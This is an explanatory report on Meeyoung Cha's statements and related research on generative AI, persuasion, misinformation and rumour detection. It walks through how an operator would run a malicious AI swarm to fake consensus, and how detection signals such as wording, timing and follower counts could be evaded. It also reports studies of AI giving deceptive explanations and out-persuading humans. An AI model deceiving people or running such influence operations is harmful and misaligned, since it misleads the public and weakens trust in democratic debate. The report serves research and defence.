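# Meeyoung Cha's public statements on generative AI, misinformation and trust online

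## Who is Meeyoung Cha, and where has she spoken about generative AI?

Meeyoung (Mia) Cha is a South Korean computer scientist who studies how information, especially false information, spreads online. She is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany, and a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). Since 2023, she has also commented publicly on how generative AI could mislead people, how far detection can keep up, and what social media companies should do. Most of these comments are short, such as a sentence or two in a press release, some quotations in a magazine, or one answer in a longer interview. Readers have to piece her views together from these sources and distinguish her own words from articles she signed with others and from what her employers wrote about her.

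### The basic terms

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, sound or video on request. *How AI is changing our relationship with truth and information*, a press release by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists as examples ChatGPT, which writes text; Midjourney, which makes pictures; and deepfake generators, which can imitate a real person's face or voice.

A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. It learns to predict which words are likely to follow the ones before, so it can produce fluent prose whether or not the content is true. The Max Planck Society's *Sicherheit und Privatsphäre im digitalen Raum schützen* (2026), a chapter in a German report on research funding, explains that a model's answers vary with the context and its training data, so fact and fake soon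 become hard to tell apart. The chapter also calls ChatGPT, which went online in 2022, the first large language model, although researchers had built several before it. The society made that error, which is one small reason to keep its text separate from Cha's own.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of the person who shares it. Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. If someone invents a bogus cure to sell pills, that is disinformation, while a person who believes in the cure and passes it on is spreading misinformation. Cha and those who write about her use these terms more loosely and often call both "fake news". The distinction still matters for understanding her work, because much of her research follows how a message moves through a network, and nobody can tell from that path alone whether the first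 sender meant to deceive.

### From YouTube and Twitter to Bochum

Cha studied audiences before she turned to misinformation. According to a late 2024 profile in the Max Planck Society's magazine, *Max Planck Forschung*, her doctoral research used the viewing habits of a quarter of a million internet-television customers to route video data around overloaded connections. She concluded that the best route depended heavily on who lived where and what they liked to watch, although the problem had looked purely mathematical.

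Cha was still a doctoral student in 2007 when she and four co-authors published *I Tube, You Tube, Everybody Tubes*, a study of early YouTube that became her most cited paper. Looking back on it in an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025), a professional society for computer scientists, she said the core challenges had persisted, including "algorithmic amplification, popularity bias, and the uneven visibility of content".

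Her best-known work on social media followed in 2010, at the end of two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken. *The Million Follower Fallacy* analyzes 54 million Twitter accounts. Cha and her co-authors compared users' follower counts with two other signs of influence: how often people passed on a user's posts and how often they mentioned the user by name. The accounts with the most followers were not necessarily the ones that moved others to act. By late 2024, other researchers had cited the paper almost 5,000 times.

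The finding is relevant to misinformation because it distinguishes the size of an audience from its response. A false claim may spread widely from obscure accounts or get little response when a famous account posts it. But Cha and her colleagues studied Twitter before the company ranked users' feeds by algorithm, and long before language models could write the posts, so the finding applies to the platforms of 2026 only by analogy.

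Cha joined the KAIST faculty in 2010. She was a visiting professor with Facebook's data science team from August 2015 to July 2016, according to IBS's *이력서* (2023), a Korean-language CV. She told the Max Planck magazine that access to the company's data made her feel like a child in a candy store, but also that she longed to go deeper into basic research. According to the CV, research teams at Facebook and Google use her group's algorithms for detecting fake news, but it doesn't specify where or how. Cha had thus worked inside a platform before she criticized platforms, and her institute advertised its ties to the industry.

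Cha got the chance to do basic research in South Korea, where the Institute for Basic Science (IBS), a state-funded research organisation, says it opened a Data Science Group under her leadership on 1 January 2019. Besides studying rumours, the group trained software to spot customs fraud, estimated poverty from satellite images and studied bias in AI systems. In the CV, IBS describes telling true claims from false ones and telling normal trade from abnormal trade as similar problems, because both involve fabricated data that similar techniques can find.

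Some of this work has been used outside the laboratory. Nigeria's customs service used the fraud algorithm and detected fraud up to 40 times more efficiently than with earlier methods, according to Daum News' *Yumin Awards honor KAIST Professor Meeyoung Cha for work on AI*, a Korea JoongAng Daily story on a South Korean prize she won in 2024. During the COVID-19 pandemic, her group also helped run Facts before Rumors, a campaign that sent out corrections of false health claims. Cha calls this approach "actionable basic science".

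The Max Planck Society appointed Cha a director in December 2023. In the spring of 2024 she moved to Bochum, where she leads a group called Data Science for Humanity. She told ACM that the group's newer topics include AI-generated persuasion, harm that machines cause, and "unlearning", or making a trained model forget something it has learned. She has since also become an associated principal investigator for trustworthy AI at the Lamarr Institute, a German research institute, according to its *Meeyoung Cha* page.

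### Does she advise the United Nations?

The 2024 Max Planck Society profile describes Cha as part of a body that advises UN Secretary-General António Guterres on ethical questions of AI, but doesn't name the body. A speaker biography from the World Health Summit, an international health conference, lists her as "currently" on the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

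The UN's own records do not support this. Guterres announced the advisory body on 26 October 2023, and the UN's membership list from that day, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), has 39 names. Cha is not on it. The member from South Korea is Haksoo Ko, then chairman of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. The UN again counts 39 members, over a twelve-month term, on its page for the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. That makes a later addition unlikely, although one member could have replaced another.

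There may be an innocent explanation, such as Cha having advised the body without belonging to it, or having sat on another UN panel. The World Health Summit biography also mentions work in Asia and the Pacific with UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's data and innovation initiative. But neither text describes what she did for Guterres. Her employer's description supports an advisory role of some kind, but the membership claim should be treated as wrong unless a UN document is found that names her.

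### What she has said, and where

Her earliest dated appearance on generative AI in this period was an hour-long talk on copyright rather than misinformation, given on 13 September 2023 while she was still based at KAIST. The host, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, announced it in *Generative AI and the Challenges for Copyright Protection* (2023). In the abstract, written in the first person, Cha called generative AI "a transformative technology" that could change how people create and consume content, and said it raised complex copyright concerns. She said she would cover the basic concepts, the state of affairs at the time, and possible technical means of protecting artists' copyright.

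In her abstract, she did not name those technical means or take a side in the disputes then under way between artists and AI companies over the use of artists' work as training material. She had already worked on intellectual property, however. According to her CV, she had been a member of the Korea Copyright Commission since 2021 and had served in 2020 and 2021 as an AI specialist for South Korea's Presidential Council on Intellectual Property. Her concern with generative AI thus extends beyond the people it might deceive to those whose work it draws on.

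Three other conference entries contain almost no evidence of her opinions. *CHA Meeyoung* (2023), from the Tokyo Forum, a yearly conference at the University of Tokyo, lists her as a speaker for 1 December 2023 and gives only a biography. The forum's programme lists her in an afternoon session with professors from Japan, Taiwan and Britain. In its introduction, the organisers warn that digital technology could strengthen surveillance and reinforce human biases. At the World Health Summit in October 2024, she sat on a panel about whether AI can strengthen public trust in science, a question close to the centre of her work, but the Max Planck magazine did not report her answer.

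The third, ICEGOV's *Meeyoung Cha* (2026), is an entry from 10 March 2026 on the website of a digital government conference that the United Nations University runs. It contains a short biography but no description of her role at the conference. She does not appear in ICEGOV's *Conference Committee* (2026), so calling her an organiser or a keynote speaker would be a guess.

There is a record of what Cha said at the German-Korean Forum in Dresden, held a few days before the health summit. She told delegates that cooperation on AI held great potential for both countries, and summed up her aim as data science for humanity. These remarks appear in a German-language magazine profile. The quotations are presumably translations, since Cha told the magazine that she had not yet learned German and had always managed with English. An English version would therefore be two translations removed from what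 she said, so its exact wording is not very reliable.

*Data science creates facts*, an English web feature from the Max Planck Society, quotes Cha directly on language models, emotion and the business of social media. The page is undated, but the writer calls her the new director, which suggests 2024.

Korean newspapers also covered her appointment: the Dong-A Ilbo on 10 January 2024, the Digital Times later that month and the Chosun Ilbo on 26 February, all under headlines about her career and research. She had earlier written a column for the Korea Economic Daily, *차미영의 데이터로 본 세상* (roughly "Meeyoung Cha's world seen through data"). One instalment, from March 2020, dealt with the flood of false claims about the coronavirus. It appeared more than two years before ChatGPT and shows her earlier thinking about rumours.

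The most reliable source is the ACM interview of 21 October 2025, which prints her answers in full, but only one of its five questions was about fake news. In her answer, two short paragraphs long, she said that misinformation was increasingly AI-generated and brought up persuasive AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

Her most prominent statement is a paper she wrote with 21 co-authors. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and coordinate towards one goal while varying what they say. *Science* published the final version on 22 January 2026. Cha is the second author, after Daniel Thilo Schroeder of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, but the Max Planck Society credits the article to "authors around Meeyoung Cha" in its 2026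 funding report. Her co-authorship shows that she stands behind the argument, but not which parts of it came from her.

Cha comments on the article in two sentences quoted in the Max Planck Society's press release *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*. *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, on the website of CASA, a cybersecurity research cluster in Bochum, contains the same two sentences, so they count as one statement. Her remark about Facts before Rumors also counts once, because the 2026 funding report repeats it word for word from the 2024 magazine profile. The funding report also quotes her on users having to trust platforms with their data, and that quotation does not come from the profile.

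| Date | Venue | Kind | Do her words survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition | Talk on copyright | Abstract only |
| 1 December 2023 | Tokyo Forum | Conference session | No; programme entry and biography |
| January–February 2024 | Dong-A Ilbo, Digital Times, Chosun Ilbo | Newspaper profiles | Quotations in Korean, with headlines on her career and research |
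| May 2024 | Korea JoongAng Daily, via Daum News | Press quotation | Yes, briefly, on Korean-German research |
| Autumn 2024 | German-Korean Forum, Dresden | Talk | A few sentences on AI cooperation, in German |
| October 2024 | World Health Summit | Panel on AI and trust in science | No; topic and biography |
| Late 2024 | *Max Planck Forschung*, Max Planck Society | Magazine profile | Yes, many quotations, in German |
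| Undated, probably 2024 | *Data science creates facts*, Max Planck Society | Web feature | Yes, short quotations in English |
| June 2025; in *Science* 22 January 2026 | Schroeder and colleagues | Co-signed article | Joint text of 22 authors |
| 21 October 2025 | People of ACM, ACM | Interview | Yes, full answers |
| 2026 | Release on AI swarms, Max Planck Society | Press quotation | Yes, two sentences |
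| 10 March 2026 | ICEGOV | Conference listing, role unstated | No; biography |
| 2026 | Funding report, Max Planck Society | Quotations in an institutional report | Yes, in German; one repeated from 2024 |

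## How does she think generative AI could mislead people and weaken trust?

Cha has described three ways generative AI could mislead people. Someone could use it to rewrite a message so that it exploits a reader's mood. AI agents could become persuasive and independent enough to influence people on their own. Groups of AI-controlled accounts could also make it look as if many people agree on something. The evidence is strongest for AI's power to persuade and weakest for this false appearance of agreement, the danger to which she has given the most prominence.

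### Adding anger or joy to a message

Cha said in the Max Planck Society's web feature *Data science creates facts* that "the emotional state of people will decide how they're going to react." Because AI models paraphrase well, she said, an attacker could easily manipulate readers by adding "a little bit of anger or joy."

The feature's writer, not Cha, adds that a language model can also assess someone's basic mood from their posts. An attacker could collect a person's recent posts, ask the model how that person seems to feel, and then ask it to rewrite a message to suit that mood. For example, a notice that the library will close at six instead of eight from Monday could become an angry message, "Unbelievable. From Monday they're shutting the library at six instead of eight!", or a cheerful one, "Cosy evenings ahead! From Monday the library closes at six instead of eight." Both versions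 contain the same fact, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

The writer then links this technique to "cognitive warfare", meaning repeated manipulation over long periods to advance a political agenda. The writer presents such manipulation as something that already happens, but doesn't name a campaign or a country. Cha doesn't use the term in the feature's quotations from her. It appears once, undefined, in the article on AI swarms that she co-signed, in a passage about machines that can keep going when people tire. She has not put her name to the claim that anyone is already carrying out cognitive warfare by rewriting messages.

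*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) found that every model tested could raise or lower the amount of persuasive language in a text on request. When asked only to paraphrase, the models tended to tone down text that was already persuasive. An attacker would therefore have to ask for the manipulation, which is very easy to do.

It is less clear that this misleads readers. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) is the closest test. It used pairs of English and German arguments, many from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair supported the same position, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then added emotion to the plain argument or removed it from the emotional one while keeping the content. Readers judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, and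 Chen and Eger checked whether the rewriting changed the ranking.

Emotion made no difference in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the set of arguments. When it did make a difference in parliamentary debates, it helped more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points on average. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

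Chen and Eger did not separate anger from joy, but they cite an earlier study by Greschner and Klinger, who found that joy and pride made arguments more convincing while anger made them less so. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, similarly concludes that asking a model for reasoning and evidence often works better than asking it for emotional appeals.

These findings are compatible with Cha's claim, because she was talking about how people react, and a reader can find an angry post unconvincing and still share it. Chen and Eger also did not match the emotion to each reader's mood, which is central to the attack described in the feature. Cha is right that the rewriting is easy, but it is still uncertain how much it influences people, and the studies of convincingness suggest that a little anger could easily backfire.

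### Persuasive and autonomous agents

In her October 2025 interview with ACM, Cha said more broadly that as AI agents become more persuasive and autonomous, "new questions arise about influence ...". She called these "emerging risks we must address now", before they become systemic problems. She gave no example and did not define human agency, but presumably meant people's ability to make up their own minds and act accordingly.

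There is now a lot of evidence on persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, except for a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

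GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when it showed people a 200-word text it had written, and between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. This supports Cha's emphasis on agents because they, unlike fake news articles, can reply to people.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts. When instructed to do so, they shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the participant's opinions and demographics added less than half a point on average. This suggests that targeting people's moods may not add much either, although the researchers did not tailor arguments to emotions.

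When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human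 speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached.

AI also drew larger donations than professional canvassers in another of the 2026 experiments, where participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Two results from 2026 bear directly on Cha's worry about influence and agency. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. But most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about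 four and a half months.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied a different danger, an AI assistant that gives false verdicts on the news. In their experiment, 589 people each rated the truth of 20 headlines on a five-point scale, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their ratings. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw an explanation. The feedback was either honest or deceptive.

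A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less susceptible, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Bad logic weakened the effect of deceptive explanations on belief in false headlines, so some readers were evidently checking whether the explanations made sense.

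These experiments show that AI can persuade people, but the researchers chose its task, recruited the participants and paid them, so the results don't show what an autonomous agent could do. An agent acting on its own would have to find people, get past platforms' account checks and hold someone's attention. That last step may be the hardest, because conversations in the main 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people will argue about tax policy with a stranger for that long without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues raise these obstacles, but they also point to reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Cha's call to act now is therefore reasonable, even though the risk from fully autonomous persuaders is still largely a forecast.

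### How a swarm could fake agreement

In a press comment published by CASA on the AI swarms article, Cha recalled that during the pandemic her team watched misinformation cross borders as quickly as the virus. She said that swarms able to manufacture synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement produced by machines, "could push this threat into an even more dangerous realm". The comparison shows why she takes the threat seriously, but her pandemic research was about the spread of rumours rather than fake crowds, so we can't judge from it whether synthetic consensus will work.

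In the jointly written article, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older botnets were easier to spot because they mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule.

To start an attack, an operator would choose a goal and create the accounts. The software maps a social network, finds communities that might be receptive and sends accounts to join them. These accounts pick up the local slang, post about ordinary subjects and gain followers. They then introduce the same conclusion in many communities, with different arguments for each, and like one another's posts so that the view looks popular. The software measures which versions get the best response and spreads those. Eventually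 real people start repeating the message, so the operator no longer has to spread it alone.

This could succeed even if every post were true or only an opinion. Suppose a town is debating a new tram line, and one operator uses 40 accounts to post that the money would be better spent on roads. There is nothing to fact-check in those posts, but a reader could wrongly conclude that 40 neighbours oppose the tram.

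Agreement is useful evidence only when people reach their views independently. If 41 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being correct, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If one person controls all 41 accounts, the majority is only as reliable as that person, and worthless if that person wants to deceive. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms would damage the "wisdom of crowds" in this way, because people would give the fake agreement too much weight. This is also why they want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging each post.

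They say a swarm could also use abuse that looked spontaneous to drive a journalist or politician out of public life. It could spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until voters accepted a postponed election. It could also fill the web with invented chatter that later language models would learn from. The article's example of this last tactic is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently so that programs collecting training data will find them.

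The Pravda network is a real operation, but it consists of mass-produced websites, not a swarm that joins communities and talks to people. The article's other real-world cases, such as deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, also don't meet the definition. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this and call the harms conditional. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, still treated swarms as a "plausible near-future escalation". It recommends research into how to recognize swarm-like behaviour from observable signs, so counting such campaigns would be difficult at present.

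The swarms article also needs better support for its claim that people update their opinions based more on what their peers think than on evidence. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, by contrast, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. David Rand and Christopher Summerfield worked on both papers, and the two findings can both be true, because someone alone with a chatbot has no peers to follow. But the impressive results on AI conversation don't test the effect of synthetic consensus. That would take an experiment in which people meet many apparently independent accounts and the researchers vary how many of them agree.

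### Are these fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. There is already far more misinformation online than anyone reads, and it is usually free. The average internet user sees very little of it, while a small group of very active users consumes most of it. Those users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they already find the misinformation they want. Producing more with AI would therefore change little, because it wouldn't increase people's demand for misinformation or the attention they have.

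They similarly argue that better-written falsehoods would still not reach the many people who get their news from a few mainstream outlets, and that journalists can use AI to improve reliable news too. Reliable news is so much more common that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for the net effect to favor misinformation. For personalized messages, the main expense is reaching people, which generative AI does not make cheaper.

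Some of this does not apply to the swarm argument. A swarm's accounts join groups that people already read, so they can reach people who are not looking for falsehoods. If those accounts could win followers and push one another's posts up the rankings, they would also reduce the cost of reaching an audience. Synthetic consensus does not depend on misinformation in the ordinary sense, so figures on how rarely people see false news are of little use in judging it.

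Simon, Altay and Mercier considered something close to a swarm in a footnote about chatbots that might form relationships with people on social media and later feed them misinformation. They set the idea aside as entirely speculative, which was fair in 2023. The idea is harder to dismiss now that AI has outperformed champion debaters in conversation and, according to some reports, covert operations have begun using it to chat with the public.

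Their point about attention still holds, however. The swarms article cites Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits of human operators, who are slow and expensive, and they note that Russia also wanted to sow distrust. But the operation may have changed few minds because few people were paying attention, or because those who were had already made up their minds. A swarm would then face much the same problem, even if its accounts were cheap and ran nonstop.

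Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that generative AI did not have the outsized effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This gives the sceptics some support against the more dramatic forecasts of 2023. It is weaker evidence against a warning about swarms, because nobody is known to have deployed them in those elections.

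The sceptics also admit that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* examines Mali and Ethiopia and concludes that the danger may arise where political actors are well able to organize digital influence, not only where governance is weak. This is a reasonable argument for watching such countries closely, but the study does not show that a swarm has changed opinion in Mali or Ethiopia.

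On balance, Simon, Altay and Mercier make the better argument about the volume of AI-written falsehoods. Cha and her co-authors have identified a threat that the older evidence does not cover, but they have not yet shown that fake crowds can attract enough real attention to matter.

### Trust

Cha has said less about trust than her work might suggest. In the ACM interview, she said that AI agents raise a question of trust, but not how they would affect it. Her 2024 World Health Summit panel is the most likely source of an answer, but no recording or report of her remarks there has been found.

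Two texts on similar subjects are easy to mistake for a single text, but neither can be confidently linked to Cha's panel. An undated World Health Summit session description is about whether social media and the decline of top-down communication must lead to a loss of faith in science. The notes to *Trusting AI for Global Health*, a podcast episode from the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI) in Germany, are about whether AI can serve the common good without human oversight. Neither text lists any speakers. Even if one could be linked to her panel, the organisers' questions would not be her opinions.

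Of the works she co-authored, the swarms article again discusses trust most fully. Schroeder and colleagues expect that once people realize how much online speech may come from machines, they will trust platforms and one another less. Some will retreat into private groups or stop posting. Others will accuse real people of being bots to discredit them. An operator might even be glad to get caught, because people who learn of one fake crowd have a reason to doubt the next real one. The article also describes a possible better outcome, in which people return to professional journalism and other sources they can hold to account.

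The headline experiment offers some support for the gloomier view. Deceptive AI feedback reduced belief in true headlines more than it increased belief in false ones. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, AI could do more harm by making people doubt accurate news than by making them believe false news. But the participants were using an assistant that judged headlines for them, and a general decline in trust would have to build up over months or years.

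Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that generative AI adds much to the practice of dismissing real evidence as fake. They point out that politicians could do this long before the technology existed, and that whether people believe them probably depends more on partisanship and existing trust than on AI. They also warn that excessive alarm about AI can reduce trust in accurate news. This is a problem for anyone, including Cha, who warns the public about fake crowds. People who learn that online agreement may be synthetic could become harder to fool, or they could stop believing real agreement as well.

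## Can detection and fact-checking keep up, in her view?

Cha doubts that detection can keep up. In her October 2025 interview with ACM, she said the harm from fake news unfolds in real time, "outpacing detection systems and leaving little room for intervention". She said this is why her group concentrates on the social and psychological forces that drive the spread of fake news. But in the same answer she also mentioned her group's recent work on detecting AI-generated text and assessing factuality.

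Her earlier research supports the worry about speed. Her rumour detector relied partly on how a story spread, and some of the best evidence took weeks to appear.

### Telling rumours apart by how they spread

According to the Max Planck Society's web feature on Cha, accounts with many followers often spread confirmed facts, while fake news spreads in fragments because people tend to read it without passing it on. Cha explains that "if they react, their reputation is at stake". The feature's writer adds that rumours often begin with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...".

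In *Prominent Features of Rumor Propagation in Online Social Media*, Kwon, Cha and colleagues (2013) built a detector to distinguish rumours from other stories by the timing of posts, the connections between the people posting and the words they chose. Its precision (the share of flagged stories that are rumours) and recall (the share of all rumours that it flags) were between 87% and 92%.

*How rumors spread in online social media* (2015), a summary in her university's KAIST Breakthroughs, contrasts a supposed Bigfoot sighting with the news that Twitter would buy the company Summize. People who spread rumours had fewer followers, and many had no link to anyone else posting the same story. Rumours also kept coming back, while most news produced one large spike of posts and then faded.

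To capture those returns, the researchers adapted a model of how epidemics spread. People who have heard a story pass it to people who have not, and each post loses its pull as it ages. A four-day-old post has one eighth of the pull of a one-day-old post. The researchers then added repeated outside shocks, such as a rumour reaching a new community. The size of these shocks on day t is

q(t) = q_a [1 + sin((2π/q_p)(t + q_s))]

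where q_a sets their strength, q_p the time between peaks and q_s their starting point. If q_a is zero, only the initial shock remains. The detector fits this curve to the daily number of posts and uses the fitted values as evidence.

Kwon, Cha and Jung then asked how soon each signal becomes useful in *Rumor Detection over Varying Time Windows* (2017). From 1.7 billion tweets posted between 2006 and 2009, they collected posts about 60 rumours listed in rumour archives and 51 events covered by news outlets. They tested the signals on the first 3, 7, 14, 28 and 56 days of each story. They scored detection by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect detector scores 1.

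| Signal | Typical of rumours | F1 after 3 days | F1 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Fewer followers and fewer tweets | 0.76 | Lower, as more people join in |
| Wording | Doubt, denial and guessing | Between 0.80 and 0.86 | Between 0.80 and 0.86 |
| Network | Small, dense groups and many isolated users | Close to chance | Up to 0.79 |
| Timing | Repeated peaks | Little better than chance | 0.88 after 56 days |

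In the first days, a detector that used only wording and user data outperformed one that used the full set of features. With eight weeks of data, the full-feature detector reached 0.90. Eight weeks may be soon enough for a health myth that circulates for months, but it is too long for a false story about an election the next day.

These scores would also be lower on a live platform, where rumours make up a much smaller share of stories. Suppose a detector catches 90% of rumours and wrongly flags 10% of other stories. On the 2017 test set, about nine in ten of its flags would be right. But if only 100 of 10,000 stories were rumours, it would flag 90 rumours and 990 other stories, so only one flag in twelve would be right.

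The choice of comparison stories matters too. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* (Singh, Lima and colleagues, 2022), which Cha co-wrote, cites research showing that false information spreads more broadly than the truth. This seems to contradict her picture of fragmented rumours. One possible reason is that the 2017 study compared rumours with notable events from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, which large accounts tend to post about. The detector may therefore have partly learned to recognize mainstream news, and a true story that no big outlet had covered could look like a rumour.

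### What changes when a model writes the posts or runs the accounts?

Kwon and colleagues studied Twitter long before ChatGPT, so the effect of generative AI on their signals is a matter of inference.

Wording looks like the easiest signal to remove, because an operator can ask a model to leave out the hedging. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), another paper Cha co-wrote, warns that chatbots sound confident even when they are wrong. But much of the doubt in the Twitter data came from people reacting to a rumour. In one tweet, someone passed on a rumour that Emma Watson had died but refused to believe it unless the BBC reported it. Real readers would still react like that to a confident, machine-written post. To hide their doubts, the operator would need many accounts replying in agreement.

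Follower counts might still expose newly created fake accounts, since these have few followers. They would be less useful against the AI swarms that Cha and her co-authors warn about, whose accounts build an audience first. These accounts could also follow and reply to one another, making a rumour's typically scattered network look more like the connected network typical of news. Strangers rarely coordinate so closely, so this could be a different warning sign, but a detector trained on old rumours would not have been trained to recognise it.

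Timing is the easiest signal to avoid. An operator can post a claim in one burst and then move on to another claim, so there are no later peaks to find.

Grouping related posts is a more basic problem. The 2017 detector judged whole stories, and the researchers used keywords to find the posts about each one. If a model produces thousands of slightly different claims, someone has to recognize that they belong together before the detector can judge them. Detectors also struggle with unfamiliar subjects. *A novel few-shot learning based multi-modality fusion model for COVID-19 rumor detection*, a later study, describes earlier work in which a detector did well only when its training data included at least 80% of the posts on a new topic.

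The old signals should still help detect rumours that people spread themselves, but they are much less promising against an operator who knows which ones the detector uses.

### The 2023 paper on factuality

*Factuality Challenges*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, is the fullest account of fact-checking that Cha has co-authored. Its 18 authors are listed alphabetically, so her third place doesn't indicate how much of it she wrote.

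The paper covers both unintentional errors and deliberate abuse. Chatbots produce fluent false statements, often without sources. In one study of AI search engines, nearly half the sentences had no citation, and only about three quarters of the citations supported the text. People who find a chatbot good at one subject may trust it too much on another. Because these conversations are private, fact-checkers never see the false answers and cannot correct them publicly.

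Augenstein and colleagues list deliberate abuses such as personalized scams, imitation of a particular journalist's style and fake profiles that make a view look popular. Their most important point for fact-checkers, who give priority to widely circulated claims, is that an operator could replace one post seen by a million people with 10,000 versions that reach 100 people each. No single version would then look worth checking.

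In the paper, Augenstein and colleagues were pessimistic about recognizing AI-written text. The best tools of the time could not tell genuine Twitter accounts from those run by ChatGPT. The researchers expected better models to make labels on AI text unreliable, and thought malicious users could easily get around watermarks, the hidden marks that identify a text as machine-made. They suggested that checking whether a claim is true may matter more than determining whether a machine wrote it. This is sensible, because people also use AI to write honestly and don't need it to lie.

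They are more hopeful about AI as an assistant. Language models can transcribe speeches, summarize long documents and list the claims worth checking. They can also spot repeats of claims that a fact-checker has already examined. This last use looks the safest, because a person has already decided whether the claim is true. But the paper cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's fact-checks, even when accurate, did not make people significantly better at judging headlines and sometimes increased belief in false ones.

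Its recommendations include chatbots that show their evidence and AI literacy lessons for people of all ages. Augenstein and colleagues also want software that detects coordinated posting, labels on AI-generated public advertisements, guidelines for journalists who use AI, and cryptographic signatures that show where a text came from. They admit that regulation will not bind bad actors who use freely available models.

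### How well has the paper aged?

Augenstein and colleagues wrote about chatbots that mostly lacked up-to-date information, but leading chatbots can now search the web. Their complaint about false confidence is less outdated. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2024 survey of the field, says that building models that express uncertainty when they lack evidence is still an open problem.

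One way to measure the problem is to count how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. Unlike an overall error rate, this count leaves out every question the model got right. This measure matters for fact-checking, where "I don't know" is much better than an invented answer.

Rahman and Islam (2025) recommend in *Hallucination to Truth* that models retrieve outside evidence and be trained for particular subjects to make AI fact-checks more reliable. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* describes how a model can give the right verdict but support it with invented evidence, a failure that accuracy scores can hide. An editor who published that explanation would spread misinformation even though the verdict was correct.

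Accuracy may not be enough for professionals either. A 2026 paper by Jia and colleagues, listed on UT Austin's *Protecting Information Integrity* page, reports in its title that experts see AI fact-checks as "accurate but less useful". The evidence is more encouraging for ordinary readers. *Generative AI and Misinformation*, a review of 24 studies, found that personalized corrections were effective.

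Cha did not name the recent papers she mentioned to ACM. Her page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, lists two from 2026 related to factuality but none on detecting AI-generated text, so the detection work presumably appeared elsewhere.

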